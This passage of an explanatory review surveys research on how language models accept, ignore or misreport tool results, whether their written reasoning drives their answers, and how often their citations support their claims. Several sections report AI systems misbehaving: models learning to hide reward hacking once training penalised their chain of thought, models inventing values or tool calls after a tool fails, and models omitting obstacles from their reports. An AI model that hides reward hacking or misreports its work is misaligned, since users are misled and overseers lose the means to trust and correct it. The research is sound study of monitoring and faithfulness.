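Models also reject correct tool results, so trusting tools less would not fix every error. Xu and colleagues found that at least 15% of the errors made by models that solve mathematics problems with Python were cases where the model ignored a correct result. They also had a language model check more than 32,000 answers for conflicts between the written reasoning and the code's output. Such conflicts appeared in 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, and in more than half of these cases the model followed its own reasoning instead of the output.

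Their remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it has just written. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the highest probability at position i of a program with n tokens, the confidence score is the geometric mean:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

When C is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to believe the result. Below 0.96, the sentence tells the model to consider improving the code or changing its reasoning. Average accuracy over five problem sets rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points for the eight models tested. Any threshold between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about as well. The four models with 7 billion parameters gained 10 to 17 points on one set, Minerva, but only 1 to 3 points on MATH-500.

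A few very uncertain tokens lower a geometric mean sharply, but less so in a long program. Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to every token except four, each with a highest probability of 0.3. In a 100-token program, C is 0.3^(4/100) ≈ 0.953, which is below the threshold. In a 200-token program with the same four tokens, C is 0.3^(4/200) ≈ 0.976, which is above the threshold, so the software prompts the model to trust the result. The uncertain tokens might determine the answer in either program.

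The score also depends only on the code, so it can't reveal a broken interpreter. It indicates whether the model was confident in the code it wrote. That is usually the right thing to check with a reliable tool such as Python, though a model can also be confident in a program that answers the wrong question.

### What a disagreement is worth

A calculation shows why the quality of the question matters so much. Suppose a model's own answer is right 80% of the time and a tool is right 99% of the time. Assume that their errors are independent and that they never make the same mistake. They can disagree in three ways:

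- The tool is right and the model is wrong: 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198
- The model is right and the tool is wrong: 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008
- Both are wrong: 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002

When the model and the tool disagree, the probability that the tool is right is 0.198 / (0.198 + 0.008 + 0.002) ≈ 0.95, so a model that always sides with the tool will usually be right.

Now suppose that the model asks the tool the right question in only 85% of calls, and that the other results are useless for answering the user's question. The probability that the tool's result correctly answers the user's question is then 0.85 × 0.99 ≈ 0.84, and the three probabilities become 0.168, 0.127 and 0.032. Although the tool works as well as before, following the advice to trust it now gives the right answer in only about 51% of disagreements. The model is right in 39% and neither is right in 10%.

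If a tool's result is right with probability t and the model's own answer with probability m, the result is more likely to be right when the two disagree if t(1 − m) > m(1 − t), which simplifies to t > m. Whether to trust the tool over the model therefore depends on the type of question. If the model is right 95% of the time on one type and t is still 0.84, the tool is right in only 21% of disagreements.

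The independence assumption often fails, because the model that writes the call also writes its own answer. In the extreme case, every call that asks the tool the wrong question comes from a misreading that also spoils the model's own answer in the same way. With the same overall accuracies, the tool is then right in 83% of disagreements, but the model and tool agree on a wrong answer about 15% of the time. Their agreed answer is right only 84% of the time, whereas under the original assumptions it was always right. The Burnside program described earlier had this kind of shared error, since it repeated the mistakes in the model's derivation.

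### How over-trust and under-trust fit together

Mathematics models also trust tools too much, which counts against the simplest explanation, that models trust calculators too little and other tools too much. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), two Claude models solved every graded problem when the tools worked. When a plausible wrong result was inserted, Haiku's accuracy fell to 72.4% and Sonnet's to 81.5%, based on fewer than 30 runs each.

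Timing may be part of the answer. In that study, 96.4% of the wrong results arrived on the first tool call, probably before the model had settled on an answer. The models in Xu and colleagues' study often had a competing answer from their own reasoning. They were also open-weight models of at most 32 billion parameters, trained to mix reasoning with code they wrote themselves.

The instructions differed too. Sun and colleagues told models to refer to the calculator's output, while Xu and colleagues, in one of their prompts, told models "you can choose to believe or not believe" the code's result.

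The two kinds of study also select different cases. Fault-injection studies measure what happens when the tool's result is wrong, while the 15% figure counts only runs where the model's final answer was wrong. A model that always accepted the result of the 99% tool in the first calculation would be right in 95% of disagreements, yet it would fail every fault-injection test that offered no other clue. A model that often overrode its code might be right most of the time, even if many of its errors came from ignoring correct results. Neither kind of figure alone shows whether a model relies on its tools too much or too little overall.

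Over-trust is a clearer fault when the model would have been right without the tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested models that solve 85% to 94% of problems unaided. When a tool returned a wrong answer, they adopted it on 49% to 60% of the problems they could otherwise solve, and some still did so when the error was large or the answer was unrelated to the question. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted false search results about half the time, but they were answering FreshQA questions about current facts, where relying on search is often sensible.

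The rate at which wrong tool results mislead models can be much lower. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to interpret images. When the model's first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%).

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, offer a rule that covers both kinds of mistake. They measure belief in the right answer by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and treat the model's revised belief as a weighted average:

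revised log-odds = (1 − λ) × own log-odds + λ × log-odds suggested by the tool

Here λ is the weight given to the tool, from 0 to 1. They prove that the best λ is zero unless the tool's log-odds are higher on average than the model's own. This result depends on averaging the two beliefs. If the evidence were independent, Bayesian updating would add the log-odds instead, so even a weaker source could strengthen a correct belief.

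Zhao and colleagues' data fit the rule's main prediction. When a Qwen3 coding model supported the right answer more strongly than the tool did, 15.2% of the changes after tool use turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 0.5% in other cases. Part of this gap arises because confidence can drop further when it starts high. When the researchers shuffled the changes among questions of similar difficulty, confidence in a right answer still fell below one half in 10% of cases, compared with 15% in the real data.

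A model can go wrong even after a tool returns a correct result. One multiple-choice question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. The model gave 99% probability to the right option, which listed both 98,770 and C(85, 3) as correct. Python confirmed the two were equal. The model then switched to an option that listed only the number, because it seemed more direct.

The way software presents a result also affects how likely a model is to accept it. Zhao and colleagues gave models the same misleading clue in different settings, using questions the models had already answered correctly and confidently. The models switched to a wrong answer in 49.8% of cases when the clue appeared as a tool result and in 69.2% when the prompt asked for reflection. When the prompt limited how much weight to give a tool result, the rate fell to 19.1%.

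A model could also learn from experience which tools to trust. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents groups of tools that did the same job but differed in reliability, then changed which group was reliable during the session without telling the agents. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns. Less capable models often left out the reliable group, while the strongest models kept using it alongside the others.

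## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

The reasoning in a trace may not show an auditor why a model accepted or overrode a tool's result. The model generates its answer from everything that came before, including the original question, so it can write out an analysis and then give an answer that doesn't depend on it. Xu and colleagues' model answered 18 after its code had returned 17, so the conflict was visible in the trace. But a reader can't tell whether the reasoning led to the answer when the two agree.

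Written reasoning is causally faithful if it determines the answer, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. Testing this requires an intervention, which means editing the reasoning and seeing what the model does next.

### Editing the reasoning

It is often unclear what answer an edited paragraph of ordinary prose should lead to. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the reasoning into an answer. The model reads an input X, writes an intermediate structure M, such as a completed grading rubric, and then gives an answer Y. The rule C computes the answer that M implies. The test has three steps:

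1. The model writes M and Y, and the researchers check whether Y = C(M).
2. They replace M with an edited version M* and leave X unchanged. If M was right, the edit introduces an error, and if M was wrong, the edit corrects it.
3. The model gives a new answer Y*, and they check whether Y* = C(M*).

Over N cases, this gives two scores:

self-consistency: F_ID = (1/N) × the number of cases with Y = C(M)

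strong faithfulness: F_Strong = (1/N) × the number of cases with both Y = C(M) and Y* = C(M*)

In one case, Qwen-3 8B graded a chemistry student's explanation of why it takes more energy to remove each successive electron from silicon. The rubric had eight items, and the grade was the number marked true. The model marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7, so Y = C(M). The researchers then changed the item on how potential energy relates to ionization energy from true to false, which made C(M*) = 6. The model then gave a 6, so the case counts toward both scores. If it had given a 7 again, the case would have counted only toward self-consistency, even though the original trace would have been the same.

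The next table shows the average score of all 12 models on each dataset. The last column is strong faithfulness divided by self-consistency, which gives the share of initially consistent cases in which the answer followed the edit.

| Dataset | Intermediate structure M | Self-consistency (%) | Strong faithfulness (%) | Followed the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | Rubric of true/false items | 63.3 | 45.6 | 72 |
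| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | Yes/no answers to sub-questions | 69.8 | 45.6 | 65 |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | Query to run on the table | 29.2 | 21.9 | 75 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | Value of each variable at each step | 46.3 | 22.8 | 49 |

The gap between the two scores is 18 points on RiceChem, 24 on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, and 7 on TabFact. Somov and colleagues give a range of 18 to 23 points for the three larger gaps, which matches their results only if the largest model is excluded. The gap on TabFact is small because models were rarely consistent there to begin with, not because they were more faithful. They followed the edit about as often as on RiceChem.

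The program task shows how a model can bypass its own reasoning. One function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so for an input of 3 the trace contains y = 4 and the answer is 8. The researchers changed the trace to y = 7, which implies 14. A model that computes the answer directly from the function will still answer 8. The largest model (235 billion parameters) had the highest self-consistency on this task, at 74%, but its strong faithfulness was only 16%. It could evidently do the last step, so it probably computed many answers directly from the function.

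A model that ignores a false edit still gives the correct output, 8, but ignoring edits is a problem when a person corrects a mistake in the reasoning and expects the answer to change. Models followed corrections less often than they followed edits that introduced errors. However, the two kinds of edit applied to different cases, and the cases that needed corrections may have been harder, since the model had already misjudged all of them.

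Stronger instructions didn't reliably help. When the prompt told Qwen-3 8B to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, strong faithfulness rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edited structure worked better on RiceChem, raising strong faithfulness to 73%. On AVeriTeC, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% and self-consistency, which measures how often the reasoning matches the answer, from 72% to 93%. But strong faithfulness went from 31% to 29%, so the answers depended on the reasoning no more than before.

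All 12 models were open-weight, and the researchers turned off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode. The results may not carry over to current commercial models that reason at length before answering.

### Letting a tool take the last step

Somov and colleagues also had eight of the models pass M to a tool that computed C. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and dataset. The main exceptions were small models that had trouble writing correct tool calls. On RiceChem, for example, Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 26 points.

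The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper lists Qwen-3 8B's gap on AVeriTeC without the tool as 41 points in the main results and 63 in this comparison. With the tool, the gap on that dataset was at most 3 points for every model.

Part of the improvement follows from the design, because the tool's result counts as the answer and the model only has to copy M into the call. The tool prevents the model from either ignoring M or misapplying the rule, so the experiment can't show which of these had caused the earlier errors. On AVeriTeC, the models may also not have known the exact rule, because the prompt told them to base the verdict on the checklist but showed how to combine the answers only through worked examples.

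With the tool, the answer depends on M, but M can still be wrong. For another student, Qwen-3 8B marked four rubric items true when only two were, and then gave a grade of 6. A scoring tool would count the four items correctly and return a grade of 4, which matches the rubric but is still two points too high. The tool can't detect this specification error.

Still, using the tool makes the reviewer's job easier. A teacher who checks the eight rubric items no longer has to wonder whether the grade came from somewhere else, and correcting an item will change the grade. In a full hybrid chain, the model would usually write a final reply after the tool call, and it could misreport the result there.

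### Decorative tool calls

A tool call, like written reasoning, can have little influence on the answer. For example, some vision models crop and enlarge parts of an image to answer questions about it, but the returned crop may have no effect on the answer.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models by replacing every crop with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. The table shows accuracy on V*, a set of questions about small details in large images.

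| Model | No tool (%) | Real crops (%) | Wrong crops (%) | Runs with wrong crops that hit the call limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

DeepEyes did equally well with no crops, real crops and wrong crops. Thyme's accuracy improved with the tool, but most of the improvement remained when the crops were wrong. On another set of questions, Thyme scored 68.2% without the tool, 73.0% with real crops and 74.1% with wrong ones. The improvement there may have come from the different prompt or the extra reasoning, but it didn't come from the content of the crops.

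The large drops for Mini-o3 and the Qwen models overstate how much their answers depended on the crops. These models often detected that a crop didn't match their request and kept requesting new ones until they reached the call limit. Requiring an answer at the limit recovered part of the lost accuracy, but accuracy stayed well below the level with real crops.

A finer test looks at one call at a time. Let g be the probability the model gives to the right option minus the probability of the strongest wrong one. For each call, the researchers compared g after the real crop with g after a wrong crop:

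visual evidence gain = g(real crop) − g(wrong crop)

DeepEyes's confidence, g, rose by an average of 0.412 after a call that returned the real crop and by 0.359 after one that returned a wrong crop. The visual evidence therefore added only 0.053, and about 87% of the rise would have happened with the wrong crop.

A gain of zero doesn't always mean that the model ignored the crop. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, g was already above 0.95, which left almost no room for improvement. In the remaining calls, the average gain was 0.55. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports that most tool calls occur on questions that a version without tools already answers correctly. In *ToolGate*, most calls left the model's immediate answer unchanged, and a filter that mainly removed these calls cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02.

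Some of these calls may have been useful checks. A person who looks up a fact they already know usually keeps the same answer, but would change it if the source disagreed. A random crop typically omits the relevant object rather than contradicting the model's answer. To tell a decorative call from a real check, researchers would need to return a crop that conflicts with that answer, such as one showing a red car where the model expects a blue one.

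Other researchers measure faithful tool use by checking whether the crop contains the right object. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge the crops behind correct answers on V*. At least one crop showed the target in 57% of these answers for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel Reasoner. This test measures whether a crop was relevant, not whether the answer depended on it. DeepEyes's accuracy did not fall when the crops were wrong, so even 57% may overstate how often its crops mattered.

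Training can encourage decorative calls. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, point out that DeepEyes earned a bonus during training whenever it used a tool and answered correctly, regardless of what the tool returned. They replaced the bonus with a reward for the share of helpful calls:

tool reward = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

If one of a run's five calls fails and two return irrelevant crops, the run scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. During a run, a second copy of the model evaluates each crop and sends the result to the first, which can then try again.

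With both changes, 53.1% of correct runs on one set of very large images included a helpful crop, compared with 4.6% with neither change. Average accuracy on this and two similar sets rose only from 76.1% to 79.4%, so measuring accuracy alone would have shown little of the difference. The model that graded the crops had also written some of the training examples, which may have favored the new method.

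### Training that makes the text less reliable

Training on written reasoning can also weaken it as evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training scores work, such as by passing a test without solving the problem. The run was not part of any production model.

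Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, of which the model discussed 89, there would be 126 at the end, of which it discussed 80. The number it left out would rise from 11 to 46. An auditor who counted only the hacks discussed in the reasoning would see a 10% decrease, even though the total had risen by 26%.

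In a comparable run where the training signal had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the text caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the finding as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Similar accidents have happened at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident there. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) The exposure gives auditors less reason to trust the text, though it doesn't prove that the model learned to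 hide anything.

The effect isn't inevitable. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that penalizing bad reasoning could produce more capable and better-aligned agents when the training pressure was low. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to acknowledge when a cue had influenced them. To check whether such an acknowledgment is accurate, an auditor would still need to remove the cue and see whether the answer changes.

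### When the provider hides the reasoning

Many users of commercial models see only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* describes Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, as one of very few people who spend much of their time reading the raw text. The raw text is imperfect evidence, but losing access to it still matters. In *CoT Monitoring*, a model that read another model's reasoning could catch reward hacking far more effectively than one that saw only actions and outputs.

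These tests need different levels of access. Somov and colleagues note that most closed models don't give outsiders enough control to edit the reasoning. Measuring visual evidence gain requires the model's internal probabilities. But whoever operates the runtime can see the tool calls and results, and can run the model with and without a tool. Hou and colleagues' judge saw only the question and the crop, so hiding the reasoning doesn't affect that check.

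An auditor who controls the runtime can also replace or remove a tool result and let the model continue. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness this way and found that agents may act even when the decisive evidence is missing. The agents reacted more when the requester contradicted the evidence than when the evidence was absent. The paper describes its results as a measure of observable support, not of what the model relied on internally.

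Because answers vary even between identical runs, the auditor has to subtract that variation:

effect of the result = share of answers that change after a replacement − share that change on a plain rerun

If 30% of answers change after a tool's result is replaced and 25% change on a plain rerun, the replacement accounts for only about 5 percentage points. Somov and colleagues avoided this problem by turning off random sampling, which a commercial service may not allow. Replacing results is also impossible when the provider runs the tool on its own servers.

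If a fixed rule determines the decision from the findings, the auditor can ask for a design in which a tool applies that rule and the runtime delivers the result directly to the user. The hidden reasoning can then affect the decision only through the tool's arguments, which the auditor can read and check against the evidence.

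## From tool results to reported claims and citations

Suppose the run in the revenue example went well, so the trace contains a price rise of 25%, real revenue of 208 million and real growth of 4%. When the model writes the final answer, it could still make any of these reporting errors:

| Reporting error | Sentence in the answer | What happened in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Altered value | "Real revenue reached 280 million." | The code returned 208 million |
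| Inference presented as a finding | "Stronger demand raised real revenue by 4%." | No result mentioned demand |
| Invented call | "I confirmed the price rise in the national statistics database." | The model made one web search |
| Unmentioned failure | "Real revenue grew 4%." | A second search, for the official inflation figure, timed out |
| Unsupported citation | "Prices rose 25%," with a link | The linked page discusses inflation but doesn't give this figure |

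Comparing the model's answer with the runtime's log shows whether the model altered a value or invented a tool call. Signing the log's records makes the log harder to fake.

Wrong inferences are harder to catch because every number in the sentence can be right. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. The goal was to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. The experiment increased both accuracy and computation, but the paper presented this as improved training efficiency, using accuracy as the main evidence. In another case, the plan called for several test settings and later code edits left only one, but the paper still described the full set. The system's reviewing agent checked whether the paper was internally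 consistent but not whether the experiment had met its goal.

### How often models skip, ignore or embellish a result

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, gave 19 models 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of the tasks, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a different value from the one the model was likely to remember. The value in the answer therefore indicates whether the model used the result. A rule-based program and two language models labeled each run by majority vote.

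| Outcome on the 750 tasks (%) | Average of 19 models | Grok-4.3 (best) | Llama-3.1-8B (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the tool and used the result | 75.0 | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| Skipped the call | 19.3 | 11.8 | 20.6 |
| Called the tool but ignored the result | 4.8 | 1.7 | 30.4 |
| Added invented details to the result | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

The most common failure was skipping the tool call, which is a specification error. When models did call the tool, they ignored or embellished the result about 7% of the time, or 4.5% without the two Llama 3.1 models. Those two also called tools in 78% and 98% of the 250 tasks that needed none, while the other models did so in at most 1.6%.

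When a model ignores a tool result, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model rejected the value (an acceptance error) or failed to use it (a reporting error). The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because they come from tasks designed to create a conflict with the model's memory.

The median rate of ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, under the rule-based labels and excluding the Llama models. The rate may be higher in finance because models have strongly memorized share prices and company values. But the rules also count a correct answer as a failure if it words the value differently, which may happen more often with financial figures.

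Two other models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, completed no proper tool calls on these tasks. Some of their answers still gave plausible values and named a tool as the source. Soni treats these as skipped calls, but a user would see a report of a lookup that never happened. Mistral may have made real calls that the software reading its output failed to recognize.

### Failures that the answer leaves out

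A tool can also return nothing usable, in which case an honest answer has to report the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions about fictional company records, such as the balance of a particular account. Every tool call returned an unusable result, so retrying could not help.

The model misreported the situation in 14.1% of runs, nearly always by presenting a value. It never did so when the tool returned an error message. When the tool reported success, the rate was 45.3% for a redacted value, 23.3% for a corrupted one, 8.1% for an empty result and 3.5% for a truncated one. The higher figures include answers that repeat the unusable text, such as "The balance is #Zx!!", which counts as a fabrication even though no reader would take it for a real balance. The rate for empty results is therefore better evidence of answers that could mislead someone.

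A short added instruction to begin the answer with a status line, either OK or FAILED, along with a list of what counts as a failure, lowered the overall rate to 0.9%. An instruction to verify the result, without the status line, lowered it only to 6.5%. The paper concludes that models need an explicit alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks it examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

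Since every result in the test was unusable, a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. Anyone who adopts the status line should also test how often it makes the model reject good results.

Newer models still leave failures out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests both models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", but omitting an obstacle misleads the user even if the model did not intend to deceive.

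### Checking a citation in three stages

A citation lets a reader check a claim without seeing the trace. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked citations from 14 models that had searched the web and written reports. A program split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations and fetched the cited pages. Each citation then went through three checks:

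1. Does the link open?
2. Is the page about the same topic as the claim?
3. Does the page support the specific facts in the claim?

A language model made the second and third judgments, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions on the third. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Link opens (%) | Page is relevant (%) | Page supports the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
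| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Citations from GPT-5.4 almost always link to a working page on the right topic, but the page supports the claim less than half the time. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that a relevant page may not support the claim because search systems often rank pages by how similar their text is to the query. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" can therefore return any study that mentions both, including one that found no effect.

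Support is also different from truth. A planted page can support a false claim perfectly, and a true claim can carry the wrong citation.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The share of citations that supported their claims fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
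| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average drop of "approximately 42%" in the abstract is in percentage points. In relative terms, support fell by 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout.

The paper's explanation is that models struggle to combine so much information accurately, but the checking method may account for part of the drop. It judges each citation separately, so if a sentence combines facts from two pages and cites both, each citation can fail even though the two pages together support the sentence. More searching probably produces more such sentences. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the model didn't mean it to cover. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, which may be small for reports written after only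 two calls.

### Finding which agent introduced the error

A failed citation check doesn't show where the error began. Many deep-research systems pass text through a series of agents. A searcher collects material from web pages, a researcher turns it into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A claim can change, or lose its citation, at each step.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested each agent only against its own inputs. The test assumes that the inputs are correct, so an agent isn't blamed for repeating an earlier agent's mistake. It also avoids comparing every sentence with hundreds of full web pages. For each sentence that needs a citation, a language model (GPT-5 mini) works through these steps:

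1. Find every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. Set aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.
3. Look for citations on the sentence itself. If it has none, the error is uncited output.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these aren't enough to support it, the error is insufficient citations.

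A sentence that passes every step counts as correct.

Two examples from AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, show how the errors differ. One researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release. The release gave the $1 billion, but the percentage came from two other documents that the researcher hadn't cited, so the citations were insufficient. In another case, a researcher cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings. The orchestrator kept the claim but dropped the citation, so the claim became uncited output.

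A claim can be a hallucination in this sense and still be true. In one sentence about a Japanese consumer study, the orchestrator made two claims that its inputs didn't support, but the cited page discussed some of the same points. The study may have been in the model's training data.

Hirsch and colleagues ran three open-source systems on 20 research questions and sampled up to 10 sentences per agent for each question. They also traced errors in the final reports, starting with the agent that wrote the final text. If its sentence passed the test, they tested the agents that supplied the supporting passages, and continued back until they found an error or reached an original web page.

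| System and agent | Tested outputs with an error (%) | Share of final-report errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q orchestrator | 30.9 | 84.7 |
| AI-Q researcher | 70.8 | 14.8 |
| AI-Q searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| AI-Q searcher, snippets from one page | 3.8 | 0 |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | 16.8 | 52.6 |
| MS-Agent reporter | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| MS-Agent researcher | 46.6 | 0 |
| MS-Agent searcher, summaries of one page | 0.9 | 0 |
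| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | 92.5 | 100 |
| TrajectoryKit researcher | 50.0 | 0 |

Errors were least common in work on a single page. The error rates for AI-Q's snippets (3.8%) and its researcher's notes (70.8%) aren't directly comparable, because the snippets are copied text and were checked only for whether the page supported them. But a gap remains even without the citation errors. Hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's errors, so about 56% of its sentences contained something its inputs didn't support.

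AI-Q's orchestrator made fewer errors than its researcher but accounted for 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. This is partly because the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the researcher's notes, and partly because the tracing method stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. Fixing all the orchestrator's errors might therefore remove fewer than 84.7% of the errors in the reports, since some of the researcher's errors would remain.

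About 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which ran every agent on a small open-weight model, 95% of final-report errors were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model's ability matters more than the agent's role, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

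The automatic verdicts are uncertain. People labeled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the method chose the same label for 76% of them. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 86%. Attributing an error to a researcher requires two correct verdicts, first on the orchestrator and then on the researcher. If each is independently right 76% of the time, both are right about 58% of the time.

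Based on their results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original snippets. The other instructed the orchestrator, "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." With either change, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to about 70%, and the quality score barely changed. Each of these averages has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the five-point gain is promising but not firmly established.

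### Choosing how many unsupported citations to catch

Both studies rely on a language model to judge what counts as support. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied five automatic checkers to the same cited answers. The share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. When one of three checkers flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same checker in the same way.

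Results also depend on how much of a source the checker reads. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the beginning of a passage inflates the unsupported rate severalfold. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters for their relevance check but don't make clear whether their support check used the whole page. If it didn't, some of their low scores reflect support further down the page that the checker didn't read.

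An imperfect checker can still be useful if its threshold comes from human labels. The checker gives each citation a score s between 0 and 1 for how likely the source is to support the claim. Goo and colleagues set the threshold as follows:

1. Collect n citations that people have labeled unsupported.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through.
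4. Set the threshold τ to the k-th lowest score, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Flag every new citation with s ≤ τ.

With 99 labeled citations and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. Now add one new unsupported citation. If it comes from the same kind of source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It falls in the first 90 places with probability 90/100, and the rule flags it. (Ties can only raise this probability.)

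The argument holds even if the checker is inaccurate. But a poor checker also gives low scores to many supported citations, so the rule has to flag more of them to catch the same share of unsupported ones. A 90% target needs at least nine labeled examples, because with only eight, k would be 9 and there would be no ninth score to use.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of labeled examples, so the threshold from any one set may catch fewer. The guarantee covers only whether sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true.

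Its main assumption is exchangeability, which here means that the labeled unsupported citations and the new ones are alike enough that their order carries no information. Goo and colleagues show what happens when this fails. They set a threshold to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using labeled examples that paired claims with unrelated passages from the same scientific paper. These were easy to recognize and scored 0.20 on average, and the threshold caught 90% of similar examples. The same threshold caught only 37% of unsupported citations in harder cases from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human labels, where the average score was 0.50. When they raised the target to 98%, the new threshold caught 61%.

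Suppose a report has 200 citations, 20 of them unsupported. A rule that catches 90% of the unsupported citations would leave about 2 for the reader to discover. If it caught only 37%, it would leave about 13, while the user still believed it had caught 90%.

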